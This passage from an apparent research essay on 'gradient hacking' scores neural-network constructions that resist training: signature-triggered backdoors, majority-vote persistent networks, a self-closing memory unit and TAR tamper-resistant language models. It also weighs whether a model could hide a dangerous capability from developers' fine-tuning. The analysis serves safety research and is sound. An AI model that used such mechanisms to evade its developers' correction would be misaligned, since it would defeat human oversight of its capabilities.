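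Their first backdoor survives the bank's training in most natural versions. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Part of the network checks each input for a valid signature and takes over the output if it finds one. The bank cannot produce a valid signature, so this part stays inactive throughout the bank's training. If the part ends in a rectified or threshold unit, no gradient passes through it, so the bank's data put no training pressure on the backdoor. The same is true of the hidden response to RSA-2048 in Gao's digit classifier.

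Goldwasser and colleagues then prove something more general. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero for all its weights. Their theorem covers any network N with d layers:

There is a network N′ with d + 1 layers that computes the same function as N and is persistent for every loss. It is at most a constant factor larger than N, and constructing it takes time proportional to the size of N.

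To construct N′, they put three copies of N side by side and add an output unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the last unit outputs 1 if

1 × first copy + 1 × second copy + 1 × third copy ≥ 3/2

Changing one weight inside one copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two still outvote it. When the copies agree, the voting unit gives the same result with any threshold between 0 and 3, or with any one of its three coefficients changed to any value above −1/2. Since a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output, every entry in the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the network. A commenter on Hubinger's post cited this construction in the exchange about redundancy.

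The proof assumes that the units are perceptrons, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A small change to a weight usually leaves every unit on the same side of its threshold, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. This is also true of a single copy of N, unless one of its units is exactly at its threshold. The unprotected control would therefore keep its content just as N′ does, and the three copies add almost no protection.

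The voting network loses its content quickly if its hard thresholds are replaced with smooth ones. Suppose each copy has one weight, equal to 1, with an input of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, and every hard step becomes the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−4z)), where z is the distance above the threshold. The output is then about 0.99. With a target of 0 and half the squared error as the loss, the weight in each copy has a gradient of about 0.017. All three weights fall together, so the copies never disagree. At a learning rate of 0.1, with the voting unit held fixed, the output falls below 0.5 after about 70 steps, compared with about 10 steps for a single smooth copy. The voting version lasts longer because its extra step is nearly flat when the votes agree and because the three copies share the gradient.

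Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss weight decay for this construction. Their argument applies to losses that depend on the weights only through the network's output, and a weight-decay term depends on the weights directly. The effect of decay depends on whether it applies to the thresholds. If it shrinks them along with the other weights, both sides of each comparison shrink by the same fraction and the network computes the same function. But training code often exempts thresholds and biases from decay. The voting unit's coefficients then shrink while its threshold stays at 3/2, and once they fall below 1/2, the unit outputs 0 for every input. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, this happens after about 6,900 steps.

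Units inside the copies can fail sooner. A unit with two coefficients of 1 and a threshold of 3/2, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, stops working after about 2,900 steps. It fails in all three copies on the same step, so the vote provides no protection.

Redundancy protects the network if a hardware fault or an experimenter changes one weight by a large amount, because the other copies would outvote the damaged one. But gradient descent changes many weights at once.

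On the third test, N′ has exactly the same loss as N on the task it already performs, but it cannot learn anything new. A bank that fine-tuned it for a week would see no change in its loss and have a strong reason to suspect a problem. The construction does best on the fourth test, since it works without adjustment for any function that a network of threshold units can compute. But it preserves that function by preventing every weight from learning, so it is general in the same way as a frozen reference value.

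### A unit that closes after one example

Both resistant networks so far begin training with their gradients already blocked. The data-theft research described earlier uses a unit that accepts one update and then closes. The post *An ML paper on data stealing provides a construction for "gradient hacking"* presents this as a possible case of gradient hacking.

In a simplified version with two inputs, a rectified unit starts with weights of 0 and 0 and a bias of 1, so it is active for every input. Suppose the first training example is (0.2, 0.7), and the error signal reaching the unit, multiplied by the learning rate, is 2. The weights become −0.4 and −1.4, which is the example multiplied by −2, and the bias becomes −1. If the inputs are never negative, the unit will never be active again, so no later gradient can change this record of the first example.

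Like Abbe and Sandon's memory components, the unit avoids the regress that made the trainable reference value fail. The designer also did not choose the content. Weight decay would weaken the record, but the weights and bias would stay negative, so the unit would stay closed.

The first step is difficult because, at a learning rate of 0.01, it requires an error signal of 200 with the right sign. Later parts of the network must amplify the signal to reach that size. If the sign is wrong, the bias rises to 3 and the unit stays open. A commenter who had skimmed the original paper thought its mechanism relied on a numerically unstable trapdoor and saw no way for it to develop gradually during training. The commenter also doubted that it had much to do with a network influencing its own gradients. Unlike Pope's network, the unit does control when its gradient disappears. But it is inactive once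 it closes, so the rest of the network cannot use what it has stored unless some other part can read the weights.

### Language models trained to resist fine-tuning

Tamper resistance applies the idea behind Pope's experiment to large language models. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a 2024 method, has an inner loop that simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model to remove its safety properties. An outer loop adjusts the model's weights so that those properties survive the attack.

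*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* reports that TAR's resistance disappears within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. That is a failure if the aim is to release a model's weights to people who may train it for as long as they like. Judging how much protection TAR adds is harder, because it requires a comparison with ordinary safety training. Several hundred steps is a large improvement if ordinary safety training disappears after 20, but a small one if it disappears after 200.

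Networks produced by an outer loop may also resist only the kinds of training the loop simulated. Pope's starting height, for example, suits about 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The language models that Bakman and colleagues trained to turn harmful after one update have a related weakness, since updates on mathematics problems had much less effect. Tests of whether a model resists fine-tuning should therefore vary the random seed, data, learning rate and optimizer, and include settings that were not used in the outer loop.

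*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* mentions Deep Ignorance, an approach with much more persistent results. It filters dangerous material out of the data before the model's original training, so later fine-tuning has to teach that material from the beginning. This may be an effective safety measure, but the model has no guard circuit. Fine-tuning takes longer only because the model has more to learn. The post also doesn't count data filtering as a valid way to create a network that pursues its own objective.

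TAR fails the second test. The post does not identify a guard circuit or report how much loss the method adds. The protected properties are learned behaviours rather than hard-wired constants, but the developers chose them.

### What failed tamper resistance implies about gradient hacking

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses TAR's failure as evidence that a model of roughly human ability would struggle to keep a dangerous capability hidden during fine-tuning. The model can act only through its activations and outputs. Developers can produce any effect the model can produce this way, and they can also change the training process. The post argues that if developers cannot make resistance to fine-tuning last, the model should find it at least as hard.

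According to the post, TAR may have failed either because resistant weights do not exist or because they exist where TAR cannot find them. The post describes the first explanation as unlikely to be provable and relies on the second.

Pope's network and the threshold construction show that resistant weights exist for some networks. But Pope's network could not do its task, and the threshold network could not learn a new one. Neither example shows whether any resistant weights would also leave a language model useful, which is what matters for the argument about language models.

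The comparison between developers and the model correctly implies that if no action available to developers leads to resistant weights, no action available to the model does either. It does not follow that the search is harder for the model. Suppose exactly one of a million possible settings resists training. Developers who try 1,000 at random have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A model that can reach only 100 settings will find it if it is among them, but if those 100 are a random selection, the chance of that is only 0.01%. The restriction therefore makes success less likely unless the model's position makes its options better than random ones.

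The model might have such an advantage if it understood its internal workings better than its developers did. The post assumes that the model is not hugely more intelligent than the developers, and points out that they have powerful tools such as meta-learning. This assumption seems reasonable for current models, but it concerns relative ability and doesn't follow from the model's smaller set of actions.

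A tamper-resistant model has to survive any fine-tuning an attacker tries, whereas the model in this scenario has to survive only one test, designed by developers who may not suspect it. A delay of several hundred steps would be useless against a determined attacker but could be enough if the developers stopped after 200 steps. The developers can guard against this by training for longer and by checking how many steps it takes to recover a capability they have deliberately hidden in a similar model.

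The outer loop may also miss some mechanisms, because it improves weights by small changes and can find a mechanism only if a partial version already helps. The commenter on the data-theft post raised the same problem for gradient-control mechanisms in general. So a complete guard circuit could exist that TAR cannot reach. Such a circuit would probably be just as hard for ordinary training to produce, but a capable model that planned the whole mechanism in advance might not need a partial version to help. Nobody has shown that a model can carry out such a plan.

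*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* lists caveats besides the immaturity of current methods. Tamper-resistance methods usually start with a model that has finished its main training, while an unwanted objective might appear much earlier. The conclusion also covers only supervised fine-tuning on known correct answers.

The replies disagreed about whether SGD can always undo what training has done. One commenter cited a conjecture that SGD approximates Bayesian learning, in which new evidence can reverse any change that earlier evidence caused. They thought this made gradient hacking under SGD sound difficult, but said the intuition was far from a proof. Another compared SGD with momentum to a cooling material that settles into a form it can't easily leave, and asked how anyone would use a loss function to make a network forget a general method for modular addition. No training data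 can change the threshold network, so it is a clear exception to reversibility, but it doesn't refute the conjecture for ordinary networks, whose units pass gradients.

The first commenter also noted that backdoors can be hard to remove without knowing the trigger, because the training examples never activate them. TAR tries to preserve behaviour that the attacker directly trains against, so its failure to resist tampering is only weak evidence about hidden behaviour that the training data never activate.

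The argument is therefore moderate evidence that today's language models could not withstand a long, well-designed fine-tuning run. This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. The post mentions one that relied on supervised fine-tuning to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability to recognise its own outputs. It had an acknowledged gap because nobody had ruled out gradient hacking.

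### Resistance found by an outer optimiser

Pope's work and TAR both used an optimisation procedure to find the protective weights, rather than setting them by hand. The procedure had access to the whole retraining run, but the network did not. This raises the question of whether the resistance should be attributed to the network or to its designer.

The first test concerns how the finished network behaves once the outer loop has stopped running. Activation patching can test this however the weights were found, so setting them by hand does not disqualify a network. Pope's network fails because its units are silent, and it would fail in the same way if he had chosen every weight by hand.

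The result is different on the test for knowledge of training. The outer loop gave Pope's network a starting height of 1.68, which contains information about the learning rate and the number of steps, since 0.01 × 70 is almost exactly the distance the bias has to fall. If the trainer doubles the learning rate to 0.02, the network still starts at 1.68, because it has no input from which it could detect the change. After 70 steps its output would be about 0.59. Adapting to the new rate would require rerunning the outer loop, which would choose a higher starting point.

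The origin of the protected content also matters. Pope chose the output of 1, and TAR's developers chose the safety properties. To show that a network protects content its designer didn't choose, the designer would have to stop the outer loop, let ordinary training give the network new content, and then test whether the network protects it. Pope's reversed experiment would have shown only whether an outer loop can find protection that leaves the network able to compute something.

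### Scores

The table below also includes James Payor's all-zero network, the two-weight network and Abbe and Sandon's memory networks. It omits *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, by Gao's group, and Millidge's essay for Conjecture because neither reports a working network. "Not tested" means the works discussed here contain no measurement and a simple calculation cannot replace one.

The networks that do well on the fourth test use flat activation functions or closed units to keep gradients from reaching their content. The two-weight network has the clearest guard circuit, but it can protect only the number in its wiring.

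| Candidate | 1. The network's own computation causes the protection | 2. Survives noise, finite steps and weight decay | 3. Adds little base loss | 4. Content the designer did not hard-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Fails: no guard circuit | Fails: ordinary fine-tuning repaired it | Not tested, but it misreads every 3 | Not tested: one chosen mistake |
| Pope's network | Fails: silent units | Partly: the output stays flat but does not stay at 1 | Fails: it cannot learn the task | Fails: one chosen constant |
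| Three copies with a majority vote | Fails: threshold units block the gradient | Passes for noise and step size; weight decay breaks it if thresholds are exempt | Passes on its original task, but it cannot learn a new one | Passes: any function that threshold units can compute |
| Unit that closes after one example | Partly: it closes itself, then stays inactive | Not tested: a commenter called the mechanism unstable | Not tested | Passes: it stores whatever example comes first |
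| TAR language models | Not tested | Fails: undone within several hundred steps | Not tested | Partly: learned behaviour that developers chose |
| All-zero network | Fails: it computes nothing | Fails: it does not recover from small displacements | Fails: it is useless at any task | Fails: it can hold only zeros |
| Two-weight network | Passes, with help from a fixed reference value | Partly: it delays the loss of content, and weight decay shortens the delay | Fails at full training pressure: 0.45, against zero for the control | Fails: it protects only the number 1 |
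| Abbe and Sandon's memory networks | Partly: the network opens and closes its memory, but flat activations protect it | Partly: they tolerate a small total amount of noise; weight decay not tested | Not tested | Passes: any string of bits |
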